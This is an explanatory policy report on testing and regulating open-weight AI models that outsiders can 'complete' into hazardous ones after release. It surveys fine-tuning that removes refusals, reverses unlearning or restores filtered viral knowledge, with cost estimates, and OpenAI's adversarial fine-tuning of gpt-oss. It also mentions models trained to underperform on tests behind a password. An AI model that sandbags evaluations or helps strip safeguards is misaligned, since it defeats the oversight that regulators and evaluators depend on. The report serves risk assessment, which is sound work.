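# Safety testing and regulation of AI models that are released unfinished

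## What it means for an AI model to be released unfinished

Developers of powerful AI models test them before release for dangerous abilities, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon or breaking into computer systems. Depending on the result, they release the model, add safeguards first, or hold it back. The test measures the model as the developer ships it. But people keep changing models after release, often at little cost, and a developer can ship a model that lacks some dangerous ability while also releasing the data, code or instructions that let others add it. A regulator can then learn very little from a correct test result about what people will soon be running. Lawmakers faced the same problem before AI, for instance with gun kits that the buyer finishes at home, and had to decide when an unfinished thing counts as the finished one.

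### How developers make and release a model

A modern AI model is a large network of simple computing units, and its weights are the numbers that set how strongly each unit affects the next. An algorithm sets these numbers during training, rather than a person writing them by hand. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) explains that the model works through examples, and whenever it makes a mistake, the algorithm adjusts the weights so that it does better. A language model's knowledge of chemistry or French grammar is stored in the weights, so a copy of them contains most of what training produced.

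AI models are trained in stages that differ greatly in cost. In pretraining, the model processes billions or trillions of pieces of text, images or sound, which takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of GPUs, the specialised chips that do the arithmetic. This produces a base model, which has broad knowledge but little training in how to answer a user. Bengio and colleagues put the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars.

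Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model, usually with far less computation than the original training. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer collects examples of the output it wants, such as correct readings of a large set of radiological images, and trains the model to reproduce them. In reinforcement learning, which needs no example answers, the model makes attempts and the training procedure rewards good ones and penalises bad ones, based on human ratings or an automatic check such as whether a piece of code runs. Developers also use fine-tuning to teach a model to refuse harmful requests.

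People can fine-tune a model without changing its original weights by training an adapter, a small set of extra weights. The best-known method is LoRA (low-rank adaptation). An adapter file is tiny compared with the model itself, so one person can train an adapter and thousands of others can download it and attach it to their own copies of the model.

A developer can release a model as a hosted service or as open weights. In a hosted release, the weights stay on machines that the developer controls, and users send requests through a website or an API, which lets other software use the model. In an open-weight release, the developer publishes the weights, and anyone can download, run and change them. According to a 2024 report on open weights by the US telecommunications agency NTIA, outsiders can then customise the model with much less skill and computing power than it would take to train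 one, the developer can no longer see or stop what they do, and they can run the model on their own hardware without sending data to anyone. Taking the file down later achieves little, since people who have it can pass it on. The company Mistral, for example, published one of its models over BitTorrent, a file-sharing protocol with no central point of control.

Hosted fine-tuning is a middle option in which customers train a model on their own data while the provider keeps the weights. Thinking Machines, which sells such a service called Tinker, ranks the misuse risk of this arrangement above that of a plain API and below that of open weights in its 2026 post *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, because the provider can still watch usage and cut people off. However, *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a joint document of the safety organisation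 Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, points out that customers can override a hosted model's guardrails through fine-tuning APIs too. The problem of unfinished models is therefore mainly, but not only, one of open weights.

An open-weight model is not necessarily open source. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) note in *Beyond the Binary* that many supposedly open releases leave out the training data or the full code, without which nobody can reproduce the model from scratch. Researchers usually credit developers who also publish the data and code, but if the model is unfinished, these may be what an outsider needs to finish it.

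### What a test before release measures

A hazard test replaces a vague worry about a model with a score. WMDP-Bio, a public example, consists of multiple-choice questions about biology that is closely related to weapons work but harmless in itself. Each question has four options, so guessing scores 25 percent. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) found that always picking the longest answer scores 46 percent, and they removed the questions that other models could answer from the answer options alone. The scores are rough even for a model that nobody intends to change.

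A company's policy or a legal rule then sets a hazard line, the level of a dangerous ability at which the developer must add safeguards or may not release the model. Tse and colleagues use two such lines, a yellow one for early warning and a red one for unacceptable outcomes. An as-shipped test, which examines the model exactly as the developer releases it, shows which side of the line the model is on that day.

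Testing a model as released makes sense when the model is hosted, since the developer decides what runs. For an open-weight model, the result stops being valid as soon as somebody changes the weights. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) describes a model that passes its evaluation and is then modified into a series of derivatives that would have failed, with no mechanism for testing any of them before use. Tse and colleagues conclude that evaluators should judge an open-weight model by what a well-resourced outsider could extract from it through fine-tuning. In their view, an ordinary test gives only a lower bound on the worst case. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) likewise holds that a worst-case assessment of open weights has to include malicious fine-tuning.

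These documents call for something close to a completed-model test, in which testers first finish the model as a capable outsider could and then measure it. Few developers run such tests. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) looked through the technical reports of leading open-weight models and knew of only one, OpenAI's gpt-oss, whose developer had reported adversarial fine-tuning tests before release. Thinking Machines has since reported such a test for its models Inkling and Inkling-Small.

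A worst-case test with no limits would fail every model, because an outsider with unlimited data and computing power could turn any model into any other. Casper and colleagues concede that enough fine-tuning undoes the safeguards of any model, so a defence can at best make the work onerous. A completed-model test therefore needs to state the outsider's budget and materials. Most of the disagreement will be about these limits, and the right choice depends on what the outsider is trying to change.

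### Removing, restoring and adding

People who modify a released model in a dangerous direction may be doing one of three things, and the costs differ a great deal.

Removing a refusal is the cheapest change, because the model already has the ability and has only been trained not to use it. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* estimates that stripping out safety training takes a few hundred examples and a few hundred dollars of computing. Thinking Machines tested this kind of change by fine-tuning versions of Inkling to comply with harmful requests and running them on its tests for weapons and hacking. It found no substantial gain in ability, and the results were comparable to those of open-weight models already available. This is useful evidence that Inkling did not have much hazardous ability behind its refusals. The results give little indication of what Inkling could do after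 training on new hazardous material, which would take a different experiment to test.

Restoring an ability means bringing back something the model learned and the developer then suppressed. Several "unlearning" methods try to make a model forget dangerous knowledge after pretraining, but they mostly hide it. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025), in *International AI Safety Report Second Key Update*, report that fine-tuning on fewer than 100 examples can reverse the effects of these methods. The examples need not be about the suppressed subject. O'Brien and colleagues took models in which one such method had suppressed biology knowledge and found that the suppression failed after further training on ordinary Wikipedia text.

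Adding an ability is harder than reviving one, because the model has to learn it for the first time. O'Brien and colleagues trained models of 6.9 billion weights from scratch on text filtered to remove documents related to biological threats. They then attacked the models with up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens (word fragments) of the kind of text they had removed. The filtered models withstood these attacks for more than ten times as long as models with safeguards from later training. Developers can use filtering to withhold an ability, but anyone who wants it back still has to add it, because the model never learned it.

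How reassuring this is depends on whether compute or training data is harder for an attacker to get. The attack took about 17 hours on two GPUs (34 GPU-hours), and Casper and colleagues say that even thousands of steps of fine-tuning may cost only tens of dollars. They say it is unclear whether obtaining the training data is a real obstacle. If it is, a developer who filters the data out and publishes it separately has given away the one thing that made the model hard to complete.

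Two things make it harder to say what counts as adding to a model. First, a model can use knowledge it never learned if someone supplies the text. The filtered models did well on an "open-book" version of the test, which included the relevant passage with each question. A folder of documents or a search tool can therefore substitute for some training, although O'Brien and colleagues observe that a person with such a search tool could also just read the results. Second, a strong enough model might work out part of the missing material by reasoning, which Thinking Machines treats as an open research question. A dataset that is essential to a weak model could then be only a shortcut for a strong one.

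"Completion" here means work after release that gives a model an ability it lacked when shipped, whether that ability is restored or newly added. Removing a refusal does not count, because a competent test of the model as shipped should already cover what it can do when it doesn't refuse.

### Three features of an unfinished release

The problem case has three features. The model is below a hazard threshold when the developer releases it. The developer could have trained the model further but chose to stop. The developer also supplies what is needed to finish the model, either with it or separately, in the form of data, training code, an adapter, tools or instructions. An unfinished item together with what is needed to finish it is called a kit.

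A model is released unfinished only if it has all of these features. A model already over the line fails the ordinary test. A developer that could not have reached the line has held nothing back, even if others later reach it. A model released without the means of completion is an ordinary open-weight model, which a downstream modifier (a person or firm that changes a model someone else released) must improve with materials found elsewhere.

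A model counts as unfinished whatever the developer's motive, and there are good reasons to release one. Researchers want base models to study and build on. NTIA mentions developers who release a base model openly but keep the finished consumer product closed. Some developers sell the means to finish the model. Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) reported that Thinking Machines released Inkling's weights for download and offered the model for fine-tuning on Tinker, and that the company was focusing on customisation rather than on beating its rivals' scores. Limited budgets are another reason. O'Brien and colleagues trained their models only until they reached 50 percent on WMDP-Bio and spent the rest of their computing budget on filtering experiments.

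Their project is hard for any simple rule to handle. They left hazardous text out of the training data as a safeguard, then published the models, code and data so that others could check and extend the work. Their models are small and the knowledge in question is a harmless stand-in, so the release is far from any hazard threshold. But if a developer did the same with a much stronger model and included the omitted text in the published data, the release could have all three features even if the developer had only good intentions.

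A developer might release a model unfinished to evade a duty that would apply to the finished one. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian, 2025) lists ways firms might follow the letter of the European Union's AI Act while defeating its purpose. A firm could choose flattering benchmarks, keep training just under a legal compute threshold, or train a model to underperform on tests. The last of these is close to releasing an unfinished model that users can complete. Earlier research had shown that a developer can fine-tune a model so that a password in the prompt changes how well it performs, which means anyone with the password has the finished model. The paper also cites a precedent from the car industry, in which Chrysler imported a vehicle as a passenger car, avoiding a tax on light trucks, and then removed the rear seats so that it counted as a light truck under more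 lenient environmental rules.

These are hypotheses about AI firms, and Yew and colleagues say that the law was still too new for much documentation of such conduct. A limited search found no documented case of a developer releasing an unfinished AI model, along with the means to finish it, to avoid a duty. This is weak evidence that it never happens, because such a developer would have no reason to announce it, and from outside the release would look much like one made for research or for customers. Still, the case for a rule currently rests on what is technically possible and on experience in other fields, rather than on a record of abuse in AI.

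### Model K, an invented example

Model K is a hypothetical open-weight model that scores 35 on a hazard test with a threshold of 60. On the day of release, its developer also publishes a dataset, of a kind absent from K's training data, and a script that trains K on it. Running the script takes 200 GPU-hours (eight GPUs for 25 hours), costs $400 at $2 per GPU-hour, and raises K's score to 70.

K passes an as-shipped test with 25 points to spare but fails a completed-model test by 10. The cost of completing it is plausible. At the same price, the attack O'Brien and colleagues ran on a small model would cost $68, although their filtered models withstood it and K is assumed not to. Tse and colleagues sort outsiders into four tiers, from ordinary users who don't access the weights to actors with resources like a developer's own. Their second tier, skilled developers with a single machine and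 public tools, could finish K.

Three variants change one fact each.

- In the late variant, the developer publishes only the model, and a stranger publishes the dataset six months later. The finished model is the same and costs the same. But the developer supplied nothing, and a tester on release day would have had to guess that such a dataset was coming or build one.
- In the costly variant, the developer publishes everything, but completion takes 200,000 GPU-hours, or $400,000. That rules out hobbyists. It is still under 3 percent of what 10,000 GPUs do in a month, and only one group has to pay, because, as Tse and colleagues stress, a capable team can re-release its modified version for ordinary users to download.
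- In the recipe variant, there is no dataset and no script, only a general description of how to fine-tune models of this type. Every textbook on the subject contains something similar. If that counts as supplying the means of completion, nearly every open-weight model is a kit.

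## Three experiments that measured how much work completes a model

The $400 price of completing Model K is invented, but researchers have measured real costs for a few open models. They trained each released model further and recorded what the work cost and how much its scores changed. The results range from a language model that nearly doubled its score in contest mathematics after 26 minutes of training to a filtered model that resisted 10,000 steps of training.

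### Better reasoning from 1,000 worked solutions

In early 2025 many groups were trying to reproduce o1, an OpenAI model that works through a problem at length before answering. In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) looked for the simplest way to do it. They started from Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an open-weight model with 32 billion weights from the Chinese company Alibaba. They gathered 59,000 questions, more than half of them in mathematics, and had a Google model write out its reasoning and an answer for each. They then selected 1,000 examples for difficulty, variety and quality, and fine-tuned Qwen on those.

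Training took 26 minutes on 16 H100s, Nvidia chips made for data centres, or about 7 GPU-hours. Qwen's score on the 2024 AIME, a contest for strong American high-school students, rose from 26.7 percent to 50.0, or from 8 of the 30 problems to 15. Adding the word "Wait" when the model was about to stop reasoning made it continue, and raised the score to 17 problems (56.7 percent) with no extra training. Thirty problems is a small sample, but training and the added "Wait" together also raised scores on a set of 500 mathematics problems (from 84.0 to 93.0 percent) and on 198 PhD-level science questions (from 49.0 to 59.6). Current models do far better on all of these tests, but the results show how much an existing model could improve with only seven GPU-hours of training.

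The training probably taught Qwen little mathematics. Muennighoff and colleagues suspect that the pretraining data already contained much reasoning, and that the 1,000 examples only activated an ability the model had. By their automatic grader's count, only 53.6 percent of the worked solutions were correct. The model improved anyway, which supports their view because it would be odd if the model were learning mathematics from those solutions. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026), which presents the same experiment, states without qualification that reasoning ability is latent in the pretrained weights.

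If that is right, it's fair to ask whether the fine-tuning completed the model at all, but for the purposes of a safety test, the ability was missing. A competent test of the model as shipped should detect abilities hidden by refusals, and arguably those hidden by a lack of practice too. However, it is hard to see how a tester could detect the latter without training the model. Muennighoff and colleagues tried one obvious alternative. They asked the original Qwen each question up to 64 times and took the most common answer, and it still scored lower than the fine-tuned version. A tester who did the same would have correctly reported a low score, and anyone with 16 GPUs could have made the report obsolete within the hour.

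The seven GPU-hours also exclude most of the work, which was choosing the examples. Training on 1,000 examples drawn at random from the same pool gave an AIME score of 36.7 percent. Training on 1,000 chosen only for variety gave 26.7 percent, the same as Qwen's score before training. Training on all 59,000 gave 53.3 percent but took 394 GPU-hours. An outsider with the wrong thousand examples could easily have concluded that more training would not improve Qwen. But the team published its chosen examples, the code and the finished model, so nobody has to repeat the search.

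This is a real instance of Model K's late variant, because Alibaba released the weights and an academic group supplied the dataset afterwards. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) describes an improved successor to the dataset, s1.1, which replaces the Google model's reasoning with reasoning from DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese open-weight model, and covers Qwen models of several sizes. A test of a completed model can therefore go out of date when somebody publishes better material, even though the weights never change.

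### Measuring the gain in training compute

A jump from 8 contest problems to 17 is hard to compare with a gain on another test. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) proposed a common unit, the compute-equivalent gain. To calculate it for a method that improves a model after training, researchers estimate how much compute it would take to train a model that scores equally well without the method, then divide that by the compute used to train the original model. A gain of 5 means that the improved model performs like one trained with five times the compute.

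Toolformer, one of their cases, shows how the calculation works. Researchers made it by fine-tuning a model with 6.7 billion weights to use a calculator, a search engine and a few other tools. The fine-tuning took about 0.1 percent of the compute of the model's original training. On tests of factual knowledge and mathematics, Toolformer beat GPT-3, a much larger model trained with about 20 times as much compute, so its gain on those tests is more than 20.

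Most of the methods in the survey had gains above 5, and the fine-tuning typically used less than 1 percent as much compute as the original training. A rule based only on training compute would count that 1 percent but not the fivefold gain. The figures are rough. Davidson and colleagues worked from results in other papers instead of running experiments, and they say they lack high confidence in any single estimate. The gains also tend to be narrow. OpenAI's method for training a model to follow instructions had a gain above 3,900 at following instructions but none on many other language tests. Narrow gains still matter for safety tests because a dangerous ability can be narrow too.

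In August 2025, Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* applied the same measure to early reasoning models such as o1 and found a gain of roughly 10 on tests of mathematics and science. The s1 experiment reproduced part of that gain very cheaply, but only by using worked solutions from an existing reasoning model. *Hazards from Increasingly Accessible Fine-Tuning of Downloadable Foundation Models* (Chan, Bucknall and colleagues, 2023) had already argued that cheaper fine-tuning would make downloadable models more hazardous, and that model-written training data might cut the cost of specialised datasets, although researchers at the time disagreed about whether such data worked.

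A limited search found no 2026 price for adding an ability to a language model, so it is unclear how much the cost has fallen since s1. There are 2026 prices for biology models.

### Restoring what Evo 2's developers left out

Evo 2 is a DNA model that learns to predict the next letter of a genetic sequence, much as a language model learns to predict the next word. Its developers released the weights, training code and dataset, but they left viruses that infect humans, animals and plants out of the training data so that the model would not help anyone design a dangerous virus. An outsider who wanted to complete the model would lack only the withheld sequences, many of which are public.

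Black, Hanke and colleagues (2025), in *Open-weight genome language model safeguards*, tested the precaution by fine-tuning the 7-billion-weight version on the kind of sequences its developers had excluded. Their main measure was perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely options left when the model predicts the next letter. DNA has four letters, so guessing scores about 4. The released model scored 3.83 on sequences it had never seen, barely better than guessing.

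Fine-tuning brought this down to 3.55. The drop was much larger on the sequences used for fine-tuning, from 3.84 to 2.16, so a good part of what the model gained was familiarity with particular examples. Black and colleagues also fine-tuned a control model on harmless viruses. It scored 3.73 on the unseen sequences, which was not significantly different from 3.55, though a test with only 12 unseen sequences could easily have missed a modest effect. On a harder prediction task, about a virus absent from all of the training, the fine-tuned model scored 0.59, only slightly above the chance score of 0.5. The released model and the control did no better than chance, and an existing specialised tool scored 0.8.

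Wei, Che and colleagues (2025), in *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*, used their BioRiskEval test suite and got a stronger result on the same model, though only for some sequences. After 0.72 GPU-hours of fine-tuning, the model predicted unseen sequences closely related to the fine-tuning data as well as it predicted ordinary sequences from its original training. For more distant relatives, 1,000 training steps, twenty times as many as for the close relatives, cut perplexity by only about 20 percent in one case, and 2,000 steps made no significant difference in another.

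Wei and colleagues also checked how well the model's predictions agreed with laboratory measurements, on a scale where 0 is no agreement and 1 is perfect. After 28.9 GPU-hours of fine-tuning, the score had risen from 0.034 to 0.164. That approaches the score of a comparable model trained without any filter, partly because that model is also weak. A more thorough test of the released weights, without fine-tuning, found about the same level of agreement (0.159), which is a problem for anyone relying on as-shipped tests. Earlier work had taken Evo 2's low score as evidence that it knew little about the subject, but the released model already had some of the apparently missing ability, and the usual test missed it.

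This work is also coming to require less expertise. In March 2026 an AI engineer with no background in biology used Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, to repeat the experiment of Black and colleagues in a weekend. The original experiment had taken an expert several weeks. *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape*, by Righetti, Lukosiute and Black, puts the cost at about $760 for computing and use of the agent, and reports that the agent never refused. Perplexity on unseen sequences fell from 3.60 to 3.09, which again was not statistically significant, and training stopped while the model was still improving.

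The comparison makes the agent look somewhat better than it should, because the engineer had years of relevant skill in everything except the biology and could use fine-tuning code for Evo 2 that another group had published in the meantime. Righetti and colleagues concede that a precise claim would need a controlled study. They also think the misuse risk from Evo 2 is most likely low even after fine-tuning, because other public models already do better, so the result does not amount to crossing a hazard threshold.

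Neither study of Evo 2 could measure what fraction of the missing ability came back, because nobody has an unfiltered Evo 2 to compare it with. For *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) solved this by training pairs of protein models of up to 3 billion weights, one with data on viral proteins and one without. They then fine-tuned the filtered models on the withheld data until they matched the unfiltered ones. At the largest size, full recovery on the measure that needed the most compute took 12 to 20 GPU-hours, or $47 to $79 at $4 an hour. The models needed at most 1.4 billion tokens of the withheld data, less than half a percent of the 315 billion tokens used in the original training. This fits the under-1-percent figure that Davidson and colleagues had found for quite different methods.

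This is the cleanest measurement of completion, but it has limits. Maiwald and colleagues trained only one model for each size and filter. Their price excludes the cost of finding and cleaning the data, which they consider reasonable because most of it is public. Matching the same model trained without the filter is also a modest target, since this family of models is relatively poor at viral proteins even with all the data.

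### A filtered language model that held out longer

The best evidence that a developer can make completion difficult comes from *Deep Ignorance*, in which O'Brien and colleagues trained language models on filtered data. The stricter of their two filters used a list of suspect terms to remove about 8 percent of the pretraining documents. It was deliberately broad and removed many harmless documents too, but the models did no worse on general tests. The looser filter added a second check by a small text classifier, and still used less than 1 percent as much compute as training.

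The models resisted 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 305 million tokens of the kind of text the filters had removed. O'Brien and colleagues say this is "not a very large amount" of fine-tuning in absolute terms. Someone who can run 100 steps has the hardware and skill to run thousands more at little extra cost.

The cost of undoing the safeguard is disputed. Maiwald and colleagues take the reported 17 hours on two chips to cover four separate runs, which makes a single run about 10 GPU-hours, or $50 at $5 per GPU-hour. They conclude that undoing the safeguard would cost less than $100. The experiment doesn't establish this, because O'Brien and colleagues report that their models resisted attacks of up to 10,000 steps. The cost of a successful attack is still unknown, since the $50 estimate is for one that the models withstood.

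It may not be much higher, though. The protein models needed up to 1.4 billion tokens to recover, more than four times as many as O'Brien and colleagues used. That was up to 0.4 percent of the protein models' original training, while the attack on the language models stopped at 0.06 percent. The comparison is loose because a token of protein data is not equivalent to a token of English. Still, it suggests that the *Deep Ignorance* models may look more durable than the protein models partly because the attack on them ended sooner.

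These models can still use the missing text if it is supplied in the prompt, which takes zero GPU-hours. O'Brien and colleagues blocked this by adding circuit breaking, which disrupts the model's internal processing of hazardous text. With both defences in place, the models failed questions even when the prompt contained the answer. But when the team combined fine-tuning with a supplied passage, every defence it had tried failed.

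O'Brien and colleagues put more hope in the difficulty of getting the data. Their fine-tuning text came from the public WMDP datasets and tests, which cost over $200,000 to make, and real hazardous data would take rarer expertise. They guess that a suitable collection could cost an attacker tens of thousands of dollars, but admit that nobody understands well how the effort put into a dataset relates to the damage it can do.

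### Why the distances differ

At a common price of $4 per GPU-hour, the experiments compare as follows.

| Model | What it lacked | GPU-hours | Cost | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 32 billion weights (Muennighoff and colleagues) | Practice in long reasoning | 7 | $28 | AIME score from 26.7 to 50.0 percent |
| Evo 2, 7 billion (Wei and colleagues) | Withheld sequences, close relatives only | 0.72 | $3 | Predicted as well as ordinary sequences |
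| Evo 2, 7 billion (Wei and colleagues) | Agreement with laboratory results | 28.9 | $116 | From 0.034 to 0.164 |
| Protein model, 3 billion (Maiwald and colleagues) | All viral proteins | 12 to 20 | $47 to $79 | Matched the unfiltered twin |
| Filtered language model, 6.9 billion (O'Brien and colleagues) | Text related to biological threats | 10 to 34 | $40 to $136 | Resisted |

The last row gives a range because the 17 hours may cover one run or all four. Every row leaves out the cost of the data and of failed attempts, which helps explain why the weekend with Claude Code came to $760. Completing Model K takes 200 GPU-hours, which costs more than anything in the table.

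One explanation for the differences is how much each model was missing. Qwen lacked very little, and a thousand half-correct examples were enough to complete it. Casper and colleagues suggest that filters last when they remove a whole field of science or engineering, and fail when they remove a narrow topic or are meant to prevent a general tendency such as rudeness. This makes sense because a model can pick up a tendency from almost any text, and can often fill a narrow gap from neighbouring material, as Evo 2 did with close relatives. Precise technical facts appear in few documents, and a model that has never seen them can't easily guess them.

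But filtering broadly does not seem to be enough. Maiwald and colleagues removed every viral protein from the training data, a broad category, and the ability came back for under $80. Casper and colleagues also mention that filtering proved ineffective for gpt-oss, the model OpenAI put through worst-case fine-tuning as a release test in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025). Developers rarely publish how much they filtered or how, so it's difficult to tell whether filtering itself failed there or was only carried out poorly.

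The protein models relied on data from each group of viruses and did not readily generalise from one group to another. Wei and colleagues saw much the same in Evo 2 with distant relatives. So an outsider who wants a specialised ability needs the right specialised data. That was less true of s1, where examples drawn mostly from mathematics also raised the score in science.

Whether the missing data is public probably explains more of the practical difference than anything else. For Evo 2 and the protein models, anyone who knew what to look for could get the data, so completing the model cost roughly as much as the computing. For the *Deep Ignorance* models, the computing would still have been cheap, but the data would have been expensive. A developer who published that data would spare an attacker most of the expense.

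In the protein experiments, larger models lost more from filtering and cost more to restore. Between the two largest sizes, the cost grew roughly in proportion to the number of weights. If that continued, restoring a model 100 times larger than the biggest one would cost about $5,000 to $8,000, which would deter a hobbyist but not a small company. Extending a trend this far from small protein models is speculative, and it may not hold for language models at all.

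### Releases that publish every stage

Some developers publish everything on principle. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), an American non-profit, released its Olmo 3 language models with the data and code for every stage of training, and with copies of the model saved along the way. The aim is to let other researchers trace a model's behaviour back to its training text, or retrain it with some part left out and see what changes.

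A release like Olmo 3 supplies the means of completion as a by-product, because each saved copy is an unfinished model that comes with the data and scripts to turn it into the next one. On paper, the release counts as several kits. It is easy to test because Ai2 finished the model itself and published the result, so testing the final model shows what the published recipe produces. Evo 2 is harder to test. Its developers released almost everything, but they never trained the version with the withheld data, so nobody could test a completed model until outsiders tried to make one.

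Published training material can also complete another developer's model. The s1 examples came from one group and the model from another, and the same approach then worked on Qwen models of other sizes. A dataset that Ai2 releases alongside a harmless model might have a larger effect on a stronger model from another company. In that case, Ai2's tests of its own model would have found nothing wrong, and the other company would not have supplied the dataset.

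Scientists sometimes hold back the risky part of their work and publish the rest. O'Brien and colleagues kept their filtered pretraining text private as a precaution, although the filter's code and the original text collection are public. Maiwald and colleagues released no weights, data or fine-tuning code. Black and colleagues also withheld their dataset, but the engineer with the coding agent built a substitute from public sources during the same weekend. Righetti and colleagues take this as a reason to control access to new hazardous datasets before they become public.

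## How OpenAI tested gpt-oss by finishing it first

Outsiders fine-tuned Qwen and Evo 2 after the developers had published the weights, too late for the results to affect the release. The clearest example so far of a completed-model test is the one OpenAI ran before releasing gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight reasoning model with 117 billion weights. In 2025, OpenAI staff fine-tuned copies of the model to be as capable as possible in biology and cyber offence, tested the copies, and used the results in deciding whether to publish the original.

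Before OpenAI tested gpt-oss, developers of open-weight models had usually estimated the harm a model could do by reporting how often the released version refused unsafe requests, according to OpenAI's paper on the test, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*.

### An attacker with a seven-figure budget

OpenAI assumed an attacker who knows machine learning well, has good infrastructure for reinforcement learning, can collect specialised data, and can spend at least a million dollars on computing. The attacker can't train a model as good as gpt-oss from scratch.

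This is a generous budget. At $4 per GPU-hour, $1 million buys 250,000 GPU-hours, about 12 percent of the 2.1 million that training took, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). The s1 experiment used seven GPU-hours. An attacker with $1 million could complete both Model K, for $400, and its costly variant, for $400,000.

Some outsiders have more resources. METR (2025), which evaluates AI models and reviewed OpenAI's method, notes that nobody asked it to consider such actors. Its example is a biology start-up that heavily retrains the model for its own purposes and then publishes the new weights for others to build on. No one in this scenario needs to intend harm or pay for all of the work, so it seems at least as plausible as a lone attacker with a million dollars.

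OpenAI tested for two of the three kinds of danger it tracks under its Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks. It left out the third, AI self-improvement, because it considered the model far below the danger threshold and doubted that some extra fine-tuning would change that.

### What the extra training did

OpenAI first used reinforcement learning to reward the model for complying with unsafe requests, which brought refusals close to zero without making the model worse at ordinary science questions. It then trained one copy on biology tasks with a web browser, and another on 264 puzzles from hacking contests. It did all of this with its internal training system, which was probably better than anything most outsiders had at the time. OpenAI published only an outline of the procedure and kept the modified weights private.

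Only the second part can complete a model by adding an ability. In biology, most of the improvement came from removing refusals and adding the browser, so the specialised training seems to have contributed less. This is reassuring about gpt-oss if the training was good enough.

The biology tests came with scores from human experts, which OpenAI used as reference points.

| Biology test | Expert score | gpt-oss after fine-tuning |
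|---|---|---|
| Long questions about creating a biological threat | About 20 percent | Above |
| Virology troubleshooting | 40 percent (average) | Above |
| Hands-on knowledge, multiple choice | 63 percent (a strong expert); 80 percent (the experts' most common answers) | Above the first, below the second |
| Errors in published laboratory protocols | 42 percent (median); 54 percent (a strong expert) | Below both |
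| Errors in unpublished protocols | 36.4 percent (a strong expert) | Below |

The released model scored zero on the long questions because it refused to answer any of them, while the fine-tuned copy scored above the experts. The zero therefore greatly understated the model's ability.

OpenAI also compared the fine-tuned copy with o3, a closed reasoning model it had released earlier in 2025. The copy scored one point higher than o3 on hands-on knowledge and lower on the other biology tests OpenAI ran for the paper. In the model card, which reports on a slightly later version of gpt-oss, o3 scored higher on hands-on knowledge as well. On four further tests by SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, the copy did about as well as o3 on average, and 3 to 5 points better than R1-0528, an open-weight model from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

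The cyber results were much weaker. On professional-level hacking puzzles, the fine-tuned copy came within three points of o3, but its gain over the original gpt-oss was too small to distinguish from noise. In five simulated computer networks, where a model must carry out a whole attack, every model scored zero without help. The two OpenAI documents give conflicting accounts of whether any model succeeded with hints.

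In the cyber tests, most of the model's failures came from managing time badly, mishandling tools and giving up on promising approaches too early, and had little to do with hacking. More hacking data wouldn't fix these problems, but better general training for agents might. OpenAI also estimated that 367 attempts at each professional-level puzzle would raise the success rate to 75 percent. An attacker privately searching open-source code for flaws could make that many attempts, but one attacking a live system would risk being noticed.

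### Two standards

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, an internal body that reviews such tests and advises the company's leadership, concluded that fine-tuning could not bring gpt-oss up to "High" capability in biology or cybersecurity. High is the level at which OpenAI considers a capability hazardous. In biology, a model reaches it if it gives novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat, regardless of what other models can do.

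In the model card, OpenAI also considered whether the release would significantly advance the biological capabilities of open models. It found that the release would not, because on most tests some existing open-weight model came close. OpenAI published the weights on August 5, 2025.

In practice, OpenAI based its absolute judgement largely on a comparison with o3. It had already judged o3 to be below High, and the completed gpt-oss mostly scored below o3. The inference is sensible, but nobody outside OpenAI can tell how large the margin was, because OpenAI has not said where High begins. METR asked for clear criteria and raised the matter again after the paper came out. OpenAI answered that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology but did not disclose them or the reasoning behind them.

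The margin may have been small. METR describes o3 as close to High because it had beaten the expert scores on three of four biology tests. The verdict therefore depended heavily on the fourth, which covered errors in published protocols. METR recommended checking that test more carefully, and an earlier version was found to overestimate performance. OpenAI corrected it, gave the fine-tuned copy more practice on similar material, and added the test on unpublished protocols, where the copy also scored below the experts. These changes make the verdict more credible than it would have been with the earlier version.

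For the relative question, OpenAI compared its fine-tuned gpt-oss with three Chinese open-weight models: R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking. It did not fine-tune these rivals, which made gpt-oss look like a bigger step than it was and so counted against releasing it. The comparison also doesn't show how capable the rivals would be after the same fine-tuning.

OpenAI began the test with R1-0528 as the main rival and added the other two models when they came out partway through. OpenAI says gpt-oss did not significantly advance the state of the art because those two models had arrived. SecureBio, which had only R1-0528 to compare with, found the fine-tuned gpt-oss generally stronger. So whether gpt-oss counted as a significant advance may have depended on what two other companies released within a few weeks.

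### How small steps can cross a hazard line

Suppose the hazard line is at 60, the best open model scores 45 after completion, and developers treat any gain of up to 5 points as insignificant. Four companies then release models, one after another, that score 49, 53, 57 and 61 when completed. Each passes the relative standard by adding only 4 points, but the fourth is over the hazard line. After two more releases at 65 and 69, Model K could be published with its dataset even though it scores 70 when completed, because it would add only one point.

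OpenAI warns against this kind of series in its paper and says that developers should consider absolute risk as well. Tse and colleagues raise the same problem and want developers to check periodically whether the cumulative trend has changed the right threshold for release. But no single company in the series has added much risk, so the company with the fourth model can fairly ask why it should be the first to hold back.

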